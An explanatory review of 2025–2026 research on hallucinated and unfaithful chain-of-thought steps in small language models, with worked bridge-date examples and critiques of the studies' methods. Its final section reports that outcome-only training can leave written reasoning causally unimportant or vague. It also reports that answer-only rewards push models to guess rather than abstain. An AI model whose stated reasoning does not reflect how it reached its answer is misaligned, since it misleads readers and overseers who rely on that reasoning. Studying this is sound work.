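1. With the whole chain in place, the answer "the Elm Bridge" has a perplexity of 1.1. It rises to 1.3 without step 1, to 1.2 without step 2 and to 2.5 without step 3. Step 3 has the largest effect, so it goes on the path.
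2. The search now looks for the earlier step that matters most to step 3. Removing step 1 raises the perplexity of step 3 from 1.5 to 2.6, and removing step 2 raises it to 2.0. Step 1 goes on the path.
3. Step 1 depends most on the passage's sentence about the Elm Bridge. The search has reached the passage, so it stops.

The key path is therefore steps 1 and 3, neither of which is hallucinated. The search keeps only the most influential sentence at each stage, so it leaves out step 2 even though the conclusion needs both dates. On questions that combine two facts, the key path can leave out a hallucination that the conclusion relies on.

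Researchers also test process faithfulness by removing sentences, but here removal only selects which sentences to count. The score depends on whether the article supports those sentences.

### One bad sentence fails the whole chain

A single hallucinated sentence is enough to fail a chain, so the DeepSeek student could score 6.0% even if most of its sentences were sound. Longer chains also fail more often, even if their sentences are no worse. If each sentence has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, 59% of five-sentence chains will contain no hallucinations, compared with only 12% of twenty-sentence chains.

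Nie and colleagues also report the share of individual sentences that are hallucinated, a measure that doesn't have this problem. They separate chains that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones.

| Model and answer | Hallucinated, all sentences | Hallucinated, key path only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student 1.5B, right answer | 21.03% | 19.28% |
| DeepSeek student 1.5B, wrong answer | 40.64% | 35.75% |
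| Qwen3-1.7B, right answer | 8.26% | 6.96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, wrong answer | 19.72% | 18.77% |

So most sentences are sound, even in the DeepSeek student's wrong answers. These rates are consistent with the low chain scores. If we again assume that errors are independent, 6% of chains would be error-free with a 21% error rate and about 12 sentences per chain, or with a 41% rate and about 5 sentences. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads a name may repeat the mistake, so these lengths are only a rough check.

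Nie and colleagues introduced the key path because some of the hallucinations the judge detected might be in transitional or irrelevant sentences. Yet sentences on the key path, which matter most to the answer, are hallucinated almost as often as sentences in general. The rise from 6.0% to 39.1% must therefore come mostly from the path being shorter than the chain.

Nie and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more common in the reasoning than in the answers. This is true when a whole chain, which contains many sentences, is compared with a single answer. The gap is small or absent when individual sentences are compared with answers. On NewsQA, 32.6% of the DeepSeek student's answers are unfaithful, compared with between 21% and 41% of its sentences. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures are 8.0% of answers and between 8% and 20% of sentences.

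The judge adds its own errors because it sees only the article and one sentence, without the question or the earlier steps. It would have trouble with "So he must be the younger of the two", which depends on the sentence before it. It would also pass step 3 of the bridge chain, even though that step relies on a false date. Wrongly flagging sound sentences has a large effect under all-or-nothing scoring, since one flagged sentence fails the whole chain. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, it will fail 46% of faithful chains with 12 sentences.

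How often Qwen3-32B makes such mistakes is unknown. Nie and colleagues had master's students label 200 responses by hand, but used the labels to check a different model, the one that scores steps during training. They acknowledge that model judges can be biased or inconsistent and that more human labelling would help. There is some reason for concern because Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from the same family, got an F1 of only 56.6 at spotting unfaithful steps in GRACE, though those steps were chosen to be hard.

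### Eight kinds of unfaithful step

GRACE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, has human labels for each step and takes its questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA use logic questions from admissions and civil-service exams. Many exam questions depend on information outside the passage, such as a new fact that would weaken an argument, so no answer could be faithful to the passage alone. Pham and colleagues filtered these out, which removed 65% of ReClor. For LogiQA, this filter and a minimum passage length together removed 52%.

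Ten models then answered the questions in numbered steps, citing the passages they used. They produced 160,000 chains with more than 640,000 steps. The eight open-weight models had 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None was as small as the models Nie and colleagues train, which have 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

To identify the types of error, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B describe in its own words what was wrong with each bad step, which gave more than 30,000 descriptions. Software grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged these into eight types. They got the same eight when they repeated the process with critiques from Gemma-4-31B, so the types don't seem to reflect one model's way of describing errors.

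The first four types in the table are errors of inference, which dominate on the exam questions. The other four are errors in handling evidence, which dominate on the Wikipedia questions. All the examples come from real chains.

| Error type | In the passage | In the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
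| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon was part of the alliance |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada or the UK | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| Groundedness violation | Nothing about where the director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome, since his film is Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned is there |
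| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | "Hogeschool" is a Dutch and Belgian term, and Finland has its own word | "Hogeschool" is the term in Finland too |
| Evidence neglect | The era in which the Circus Maximus was built | The passages do not mention when it was built |

Groundedness violations make up 46.2% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions in the test set. On the exam questions, overreaching claims and wrong argument readings are the most common errors, at 34.4% each. Some of these errors are much easier to miss than others. A reader who knows the passage will notice a false claim that Napoleon joined his enemies, but "every" in place of "almost all" looks like an ordinary paraphrase.

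### Why the GRACE rates are not typical rates

In the GRACE test set, 43.7% of the steps written by the five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters are unfaithful, compared with 23.8% for the three models with 27 to 35 billion. Size again explains only part of the variation. The smaller group consists of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini has the highest rate, at 58.1%. Gemma-4-31B has the lowest, at 16.1%.

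These percentages don't show how often the models are unfaithful in general, because Pham and colleagues deliberately made the test set difficult. Three model judges labelled every step in the full collection as faithful or unfaithful, and all three agreed on 79.2% of the steps. The researchers built the test set from chains on which the judges disagreed, keeping 437 chains with 2,044 steps. Two people labelled each step independently, and a third settled disagreements. The pairs agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1).

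Choosing disputed chains leaves out many obviously clean ones, which raises the rates, and many obviously wrong ones, which lowers them. Another part of the same paper suggests that the first effect is larger. Before a training experiment, Pham and colleagues had two model judges score new chains from three Qwen3 models, without selecting for disagreement. The judges found about 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps unfaithful, compared with 23% to 26% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 22% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The 22% figure is about half the average for the 7-to-14-billion-parameter group in the test set, but the comparison is loose because people, not models, judged the test set.

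Qwen3-1.7B's rate of 32% is also well above the 8% to 20% that Nie and colleagues found on NewsQA. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because a model has more chances to make a mistake when linking facts across several passages than when finding one fact in an article. The papers also divide the text differently. A GRACE step can run to several sentences, and one false claim makes the whole step unfaithful.

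In the test set, 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. The selection affects this number too, so it is not the chance that a hallucination is harmless.

In some of those chains, a later step corrects the error. One example given to Qwen3-8B uses the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while claiming it is sound. A man has sold a bicycle with bad brakes, knowing very little about its condition. The model's first step labels this fraud. Its second step adds that he may not have known about the brakes, and the model then picks the right answer. The chain still contains an unfaithful step, so an all-or-nothing score would fail it.

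*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether the current step introduces something incorrect or unsupported from whether the reasoning so far, as a whole, has gone wrong. This offers a way to separate out cases like the bicycle chain, which has a bad first step but is sound by the end. Neither Nie and colleagues' chain score nor the GRACE step rate makes this distinction, so both count corrected mistakes along with uncorrected ones.

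### Other small models in 2026

Hallucinated sentences seem more common when models answer from memory, without a passage. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested six models this way and found a false fact in 27% to 55% of their reasoning sentences. On TriviaQA, the share fell with size, from 41.9% for Qwen3-4B to 32.2% for Qwen3-8B and 26.9% for Qwen3-14B. On questions about stories that the researchers had first trained the models on, it was about 50% for the two smaller Qwen3 models and 44% for the largest. These figures measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to context, because the models were given no text to draw on.

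Other measurements from 2026 supply a text but check only the answers. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, models with up to 20 billion parameters average 0.61 for faithfulness, compared with 0.81 for models above 70 billion. Scores vary widely among the small models. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 0.81, as high as most of the large ones, while SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 0.20.

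The weakest models may barely use the text they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters a passage that contained the answer, and sorted 2,588 of their failures by type. In most failures, the model's output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. This was true of every failure by the smallest model, 64% of those at 1.5 billion parameters and 61% at 7 billion. These are percentages of failures, not of all answers. Automatic rules did the sorting, so a correct paraphrase in unusual words could have been misclassified.

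Gemma 4 E4B, a newer small model with about 4 billion parameters, does much better. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs this model on the user's own device. When given the right source document, the model hallucinated in 2.6% to 3.6% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B, which is roughly a hundred times larger, hallucinated in 1.0% to 3.7% on the same test. The older Gemma 3n, in the same size class as Gemma 4 E4B, did so in 6.3% to 6.7%. A small model can therefore give answers about as faithful as a very large one's, but these rates don't measure how faithful its reasoning is.

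## Why do hallucinated steps arise, and do they matter when the answer is right?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of hallucinated steps: slips on facts the model has learned, shallow pattern matching, early errors that lead to later ones, and the training method. Most of the evidence comes from models with at least 4 billion parameters. Much of it concerns false statements in mathematics or general knowledge, so it may not apply to a 1-billion-parameter model that misreads a passage.

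A hallucinated step can matter even when the answer is right, because the same misreading could produce a wrong answer to another question about the same text. Nie and colleagues tested this on two very small models, but their design probably makes the problem look bigger than it is. These hallucinated steps are failures of context faithfulness, although some proposed causes depend on what happens inside the model.

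### Slips on facts the model knows

A model may state something false partway through a chain of reasoning even though it would get the same fact right if asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 2,500 mathematics problems. For each wrong answer, they used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to find the earliest sentence that made the reasoning go wrong. If that sentence contradicted the problem or an earlier part of the chain, they classed it as a context conflict.

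If the sentence instead contained a self-contained mathematical error, the large model rewrote it as a separate question, and the small model answered that question with nothing else in the prompt. If the small model was wrong again, the error counted as a gap in its knowledge. Otherwise, it counted as a slip on a known fact, which the researchers call a context-sensitive factual hallucination. In one of their examples, a model correctly lists the eleven proper divisors of 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284.

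The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, along with a second analysis of the same chains by a different judge.

| Judge | Correct answer | Slip on a known fact | Context conflict | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.32% | 22.76% | 7.12% | 3.80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.40% | 21.00% | 10.20% | 4.40% |

Slips on known facts therefore make up 68% of the errors according to one judge and 59% according to the other.

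This doesn't establish that the surrounding text caused the slips. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum wrong 10% of the time, whatever comes before it. The researchers retested only the sums the model had got wrong, so it would get 90% of those right on the second try, and all of these would count as context-sensitive. A better test would have the model write the same step several times in its original context and check whether it makes the mistake more often there than in isolation.

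A second experiment gives better evidence that context matters. Hu and colleagues added irrelevant but misleading details to problems without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 94.76% to 81.50% on GSM8K and from 86.20% to 80.20% on the harder MATH-500. But these details were in the question and were designed to mislead the model, unlike most of what a model writes in its own chain.

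Neither experiment covers the kind of error in the bridge example. Giving 1950 as the Oak Bridge's opening year would be a context conflict because it contradicts the supplied text, and the study didn't run the isolation test on context conflicts. It would be easy to adapt the test by giving the model the passage and asking only when the Oak Bridge opened. Knowledge gaps were rarer in the more accurate Thinking model, which suggests that they might be more common in models below 4 billion parameters, but the study didn't include any models that small.

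Hu and colleagues' remedy assumes that if a model usually gets a fact right, most of its other rollouts will contradict an occasional error. During GRPO training, the model compares each step with the other rollouts for the same question. Rollouts that support the step raise its score and those that contradict it lower the score, with a weight of 0.8 if the rollout reached the right answer and 0.2 if it didn't. The score then adjusts the step's advantage by up to 20% in either direction.

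The four bridge rollouts from the GRPO example show how weak this adjustment can be. The other three rollouts all contradict the false date in rollout A, so that step scores −0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.2, while the other two steps in A score 0.8 and 0.4. With the paper's settings, the false step's advantage falls only from 1 to 0.93, so training still reinforces it. The advantage of the correct date in rollout B also falls to 0.93, because rollout A contradicts it and has the right answer. The method measures agreement between rollouts without checking the passage, so it would do better in a group where most rollouts give the correct date.

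After this training, the share of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's outputs with slips on known facts fell from 22.76% to 16.90%, while the share with context conflicts rose slightly, from 7.12% to 7.68%. Hu and colleagues compared these results only with the model before this training, so ordinary GRPO might have reduced the slips just as much.

### Shallow pattern matching

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a cause inside the network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state at any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to choose at that point. The "reasoning score" measures how much these probabilities still differ from the final ones in the late layers:

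score of a step = average of JSD(final-layer probabilities, layer-*j* probabilities)

The average covers all the tokens in the step and a selection of late layers *j*. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. In bits, it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose the model is choosing between 1950 and 1911 as the Oak Bridge's opening year. If a late layer gives 1950 a probability of 0.8 and the final layer gives it 0.9, the divergence is about 0.01. If the late layer gives it only 0.1 while the final layer stays at 0.9, the divergence is about 0.53. Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching and a higher one as deeper reasoning.

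To check this interpretation, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student math problems that contained an irrelevant remark. Steps that GPT-4o judged to be misled by the remark had significantly lower scores than other steps. On a wider set of math, science and multi-step factual questions, scores also fluctuated more at the start of hallucinated chains than at the start of sound ones. Very high scores were also a bad sign, because when the score jumped sharply from one step to the next, the earlier step was often correct and the later one introduced an error. The researchers attribute this to overthinking.

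If both low and high scores can accompany errors, a step's score alone doesn't explain why the step went wrong. A low score could also be harmless, since copying a date correctly from a passage may need little work in the late layers. A detector that combined the score with the other patterns had an AUC of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.65 on science and 0.74 on multi-step questions. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated chain above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.) GPT-4o, which only read the text, had AUCs of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

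Sun and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with an extra reward based on the score. These were the only models near the size of those that Nie and colleagues train. The DeepSeek student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 78.8%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, or one more problem out of 30. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the reward reduced hallucinated steps.

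### Early errors that carry forward

A model generates each reasoning step from the ones before it, so a false step can become a premise for later ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step points to a wrong answer, its final answer is also likely to be wrong. This could be because early errors spread, or because hard questions cause errors throughout a chain.

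*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tracks how errors spread through a chain of reasoning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 labelled whether each step introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. For the distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, 13.74% of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning had gone wrong at 27.64% of steps. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity estimated both labels at each step. In the examples shown, its estimated probability that the reasoning had gone wrong rose quickly after a bad step and fell only after several good ones.

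Part of that slow recovery may come from how the researchers trained the classifier. They penalised it when its estimate for the whole chain was lower than its estimate for the current step, but not when it was higher. This pushes the whole-chain estimate up after a bad step without pulling it down after a good one.

The labels are also a poor guide to the reasoning that precedes right answers. Claude had information on whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers discarded any chain whose final state didn't match. A chain that reached the right answer without fixing its error was therefore either labelled as recovered or dropped from the data.

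In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) compared the hidden states (the network's internal activity) of correct steps, first errors and later steps in instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. 83.9% of first errors fell outside the normal range for correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. They had chosen their projection of the hidden states to separate first errors from correct steps, which partly explains the 83.9% figure.

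The lower number for later steps could mean that the models recovered, or that they reasoned normally from a false premise. Step 3 of the flawed bridge chain is an example of the latter, since "Elm opened first" follows from 1904 and 1950. The labels don't distinguish between the two explanations, because Alvarez and Baheri counted every step after the first error as wrong.

Inserting an error on purpose is a more direct test. When von Recum and colleagues did this, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student recovered least, so early errors carry forward in at least one very small model. However, their experiments used mathematics and logic-style reasoning, with no source passage to return to. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, suggests inserting supported, unsupported and refuted premises and measuring how often the model reuses each, which would also work for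 tasks with a source passage.

### The training recipe

How a reasoning model is trained may also affect how often it hallucinates. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used questions that test factual knowledge to compare models trained in three ways. The first group trained on worked examples of reasoning (a "cold start") and then by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The second had only the reinforcement learning, and the third had only distillation from a larger model.

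The study covers 12 pairs of models, according to *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. All four pairs with the full training recipe improved on both sets of factual questions. The three pairs with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, and most pairs with either partial recipe got worse on both sets. According to the review, the data, rewards and optimisation changed together, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one.

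Li and Ng (2025) were more pessimistic in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, including the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on three benchmarks. Most of the errors they examined by hand came from incorrect reasoning steps, and they suspect the cause is rewarding only the final answer. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that the two studies disagree about whether models with the full recipe hallucinate more.

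Distillation is the relevant training method for very small models, but it can't alone explain how often they hallucinate. Qwen3-0.6B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student both learned from larger models, yet Qwen3-0.6B's answers are faithful far more often. The base model, the teacher, the data and the form of distillation could all contribute to the difference. A better-controlled experiment would train copies of one small model with different methods but the same data and budget, then count hallucinated steps when they answer from supplied passages.

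### How a bad step can come before a right answer

Right answers after faulty reasoning are common in somewhat larger models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning chains from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. The average rose to 67.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts. The paper counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's scale, so a different cutoff would change these percentages.

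Sometimes the false step makes no difference to the answer. It may be irrelevant, such as a wrong date for the Oak Bridge's rebuilding, or relevant but not wrong enough to change the answer, such as the date of 1950 in the flawed bridge chain.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the question is how many years passed between the two openings, and the model misreads the dates as 1914 and 1921. Both dates are off by ten years in the same direction, so the difference is still seven. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) has a category for this kind of numerical coincidence. It also describes models that test a few small numbers, state a general rule and happen to be right about the case in question.

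In other chains, the error disappears. In one of the paper's examples, a model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and then gives the correct value, *x* = 73, in the next step. The model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down, or it may already have had the answer and not needed the equation, and the text would look the same in both cases.

Other tests can help tell these apart. If a model gives the same answer without the passage, it may be relying on memory. Removing the written steps, as Lanham and colleagues did, shows whether the model needed them. Nie and colleagues suggest that models may reach correct answers through latent knowledge or shortcuts.

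These cases differ in process faithfulness, since a chain that jumps from −827 to 73 leaves out whatever produced the answer. A model that has misread the Oak Bridge's date should also get other questions about that date wrong, while one that wrote the wrong date but didn't use it might answer them correctly.

### Do the same errors cause wrong answers elsewhere?

Nie and colleagues tested whether hallucinated steps lead to failures on new questions. They took NewsQA examples that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student and Qwen3-1.7B had answered correctly, but with at least one hallucinated sentence in the chain. GPT-5.2 received the article, the original question and the chain with the hallucinated sentences marked, and wrote five new questions designed to trigger the same mistake. The small model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the question it got wrong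 most often.

In the bridge example, a suitable question would be "How many years after the Elm Bridge did the Oak Bridge open?" The right answer is 7. A model that still used 1950 as the Oak Bridge's opening date would answer 46, so the false date, which didn't affect the earlier answer, would make this one wrong.

The DeepSeek student gave unfaithful answers to 59.48% of the new questions, compared with 32.6% of ordinary NewsQA questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 48.75% and 8.0%, though a later table in the paper implies 47.75% for the new questions. Nie and colleagues conclude that a right answer can hide reasoning flaws that lead to severe errors on new questions.

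However, keeping the hardest of five questions raises the failure rate even if hallucinated steps have no effect. The table shows how high the rate could go if the new questions were no harder on average than ordinary ones and the model's failures on them were independent.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Hardest of five, failures random | Hardest of five, each question always or never fails | Reported |
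|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 32.6% | 57% | 86% | 59.48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0% | 23% | 34% | 48.75% |

The "random" column assumes that every attempt at every question has the ordinary chance of failing, and that the reported rate uses the same five attempts used to select the question. Asking the chosen question again would remove this part of the inflation. The next column assumes that the model always fails some questions and never fails others, so asking again wouldn't reduce the inflation.

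Selection alone could therefore account for the DeepSeek student's result. The true starting rate may be lower than 32.6%, though, because the experiment used only examples that the model had answered correctly once. Qwen3-1.7B's result is harder to explain this way because its reported rate is about 15 points above the highest that selection could produce from ordinary questions. The new questions were therefore probably harder for it.

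The questions could be harder for reasons unrelated to the hallucinated step. GPT-5.2 had instructions to write "highly adversarial" questions, each with at least one extra distractor and an answer that takes at least two steps to work out. A small model might fail questions like these even if its original chain had been perfect. A few questions may also be unanswerable from the article, and trying to answer them would count against the model.

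A control group would separate the harm done by hallucinated sentences from the difficulty of the questions. GPT-5.2 could write equally adversarial questions about sentences in the same articles that the model had got right. The researchers would generate five candidates and select the hardest in the same way. If the model failed more often on the questions about its hallucinated sentences, that would be evidence of harm. Choosing the hardest question from one set of attempts and measuring failures on a fresh set would also remove the part of the inflation due to chance.

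It would help to look at the wrong answers too. If the model answers that the Oak Bridge opened 46 years after the Elm Bridge, it has probably reused the false date. If it answers 5 years, it has made a different mistake, which may be unrelated to the hallucination.

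## Does rewarding only correct answers make the reasoning worse?

Rewarding only correct answers can make a small model's reasoning worse, but the effect depends on the task, the model and the measure. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student this way, its answers became more faithful to the passage but its chains of thought became less so, which is a loss of context faithfulness. The results for process faithfulness are mixed, because models come to rely more on their written reasoning on some tasks and stop using it on others.

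### More faithful answers, less faithful chains

Nie and colleagues trained the DeepSeek student with GRPO on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using a reward that depended only on the answer. They tested it on NewsQA during training. The answer faithful rate rose, but the share of chains with no hallucinated sentence fell. They attribute this fall to the reward reinforcing hallucinated steps when the answer is right, as in rollout A of the bridge example.

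The paper shows this only as curves. In an earlier test, only 6% of this model's NewsQA chains were free of hallucinated sentences before training. If the chain curve starts there, it can't fall by more than 6 percentage points.

Longer chains could also explain the drop, since one bad sentence makes the whole chain fail. Qwen3-1.7B generated about eight times as many tokens under ordinary GRPO as under Nie and colleagues' method. The share of hallucinated sentences would help settle this, but their table gives it only for the original models and their own method.

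The improvement in answers didn't extend to the other two models. The table shows averages over the five datasets before and after outcome-only GRPO.

| Model | Answer faithful rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 66.20 → 77.29 | 44.87 → 38.71 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.32 → 80.00 | 60.21 → 63.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.12 → 81.80 | 69.25 → 69.90 |

Qwen3-0.6B's drop in faithfulness is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Qwen3-1.7B's drop is about five times that variation, so for this model the outcome reward made even the answers less faithful.

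The DeepSeek student's F1 fell by 6 points, which is surprising because the model was rewarded for correct answers. The biggest drop was on TriviaQA, from 51.46 to 34.76, although its answers there became more faithful. Its answers may have become longer, which would reduce their word overlap with the reference answers without making them unsupported.

After outcome-only training, both models that Nie and colleagues tested did better on the adversarial questions they built from hallucinated steps. The DeepSeek student's answer faithful rate rose from 40.52% to 52.94%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 52.25% to 62.16%. Yet Nie and colleagues also argue that this training leads to severe errors on those questions.

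This isn't good evidence for outcome rewards either. The researchers chose the questions that the original models failed most often, so a retrained model could score higher just by failing on different questions. On ordinary NewsQA questions, Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 92.00% to 81.68%.

Other groups' experiments don't show that rewarding only correct answers makes the steps more faithful. Pham and colleagues found that faithfulness fell in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of reward. Gui and colleagues found that the share of faithful steps stayed roughly flat in their baselines trained the same way.

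### Why might hallucination increase?

In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), Li and Ng (2025) give three mathematical reasons why outcome-only training could cause hallucinations. They assume a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

1. **Noisy updates.** Suppose the model answers correctly with probability *p*, and each right answer changes its parameters by an amount *g*. Wrong answers change nothing. The average update is *pg* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*g*², so the standard deviation is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times the average. The two are equal if the model is right half the time, but the standard deviation is about ten times the average if it is right once in a hundred tries. Training on hard questions therefore consists of long stretches without any signal and an occasional large jump.
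2. **Forced randomness.** To find right answers that it rarely produces, the model has to keep trying a wide range of outputs. Li and Ng argue that this makes hallucinations more likely.
3. **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns 0. Nothing in the reward then pushes it towards a different answer.

The first and third reasons explain why a model might fail to improve, but not why it would start to hallucinate more, since a model stuck on a wrong answer was already wrong. GRPO can also stall when every rollout in a group is right, because all the advantages are then zero. Any hallucinated steps in those rollouts go uncorrected, but they aren't reinforced.

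The second reason would predict more hallucinations because of greater randomness, but reinforcement learning of this kind typically narrows the range of a model's outputs, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026). Li and Ng's proof also requires every unexplored output to keep some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a million, at most a million outputs can meet it, and there are far more possible chains of thought.

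A simpler explanation is that the model learns to guess. Suppose it can't work out which of two bridges opened first. It gets no reward for "I don't know", but naming either bridge gives it an even chance of a reward of 1. Gui and colleagues argue that maximising correctness alone therefore drives a model to attempt every question, however unsure it is. This would encourage unsupported answers, and probably unsupported steps leading up to them.

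Li and Ng's evidence is about factual truth, not faithfulness to a passage, and much of it doesn't involve reinforcement learning. They compared six pairs of models, but in four of them the reasoning model was a DeepSeek student, trained only by distillation. Those students had some of the worst scores. On HaluEval, which asks a model to pick the factually correct answer from two, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was right 11.6% of the time, compared with 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random guessing would score 50%, so some of these failures may come from not giving a usable answer.

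DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 51.8% on the same test, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* generally found the opposite for models trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to measure whether the reasoning matters

A model could also keep its reasoning true to the passage but stop using that reasoning to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by tracking two new measures during outcome-only training.

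The first, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the chain after each token and makes the model answer at once:

causal importance = (1/*T*) × the sum of JSD(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) for *k* = 1 to *T*

*T* is the number of tokens in the chain, and *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first *k* tokens, so *p*_T is that probability after the whole chain. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied here to two outcomes, "the eventual answer" and "any other answer".

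Suppose the question is how many years passed between the openings of the two bridges, and for simplicity we cut the chain after each sentence instead of each token. The model gives "7" a probability of 0.1 after the first date, 0.8 after the second and 0.9 after the subtraction. The divergences from the final 0.9 are about 0.53, 0.01 and 0, so the score is 0.18. If the model had already given "7" a probability of 0.8 after the first date, the score would be about 0.01, because the rest of the chain would barely have changed its answer.

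The score also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the first chain had seven more sentences of checking at the end, with the probability staying at 0.9, its score would drop to about 0.05, even though the model would have needed the two dates just as much.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain that includes both dates and an instruction to subtract them should pass. One that contains only "compare the dates and work out the gap" should fail, since GPT-4o-mini can't do this without the question.

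Neither sufficiency nor causal importance tests context faithfulness. If the chain contains a hallucinated opening date of 1950 for the Oak Bridge, GPT-4o-mini can follow it to the same wrong answer, 46, with or without the question. The chain then has full sufficiency. It can also have high causal importance if the false date led the model to its answer.

### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as sorting words, solving small sudokus and rotating matrices. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the chain of reasoning short made little difference to the answer.

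Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the chains came to include concrete calculations that the model used. On a matrix-transformation task, accuracy also improved, but the chains shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

The 50-point mark is only a rough guide. When the researchers ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance still rose, from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

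Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of the other tasks, so they also trained it to answer without a chain of reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the model that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

Outcome rewards therefore seem to let the written reasoning get worse where it isn't helping the model answer correctly. This has little effect on accuracy, but it will mislead a reader who takes the reasoning as an explanation. Something similar could happen with easy open-book questions, where a model may only need to look up one fact. The ReasoningGym results don't show whether it does, because none of the 40 tasks is open-book question answering.

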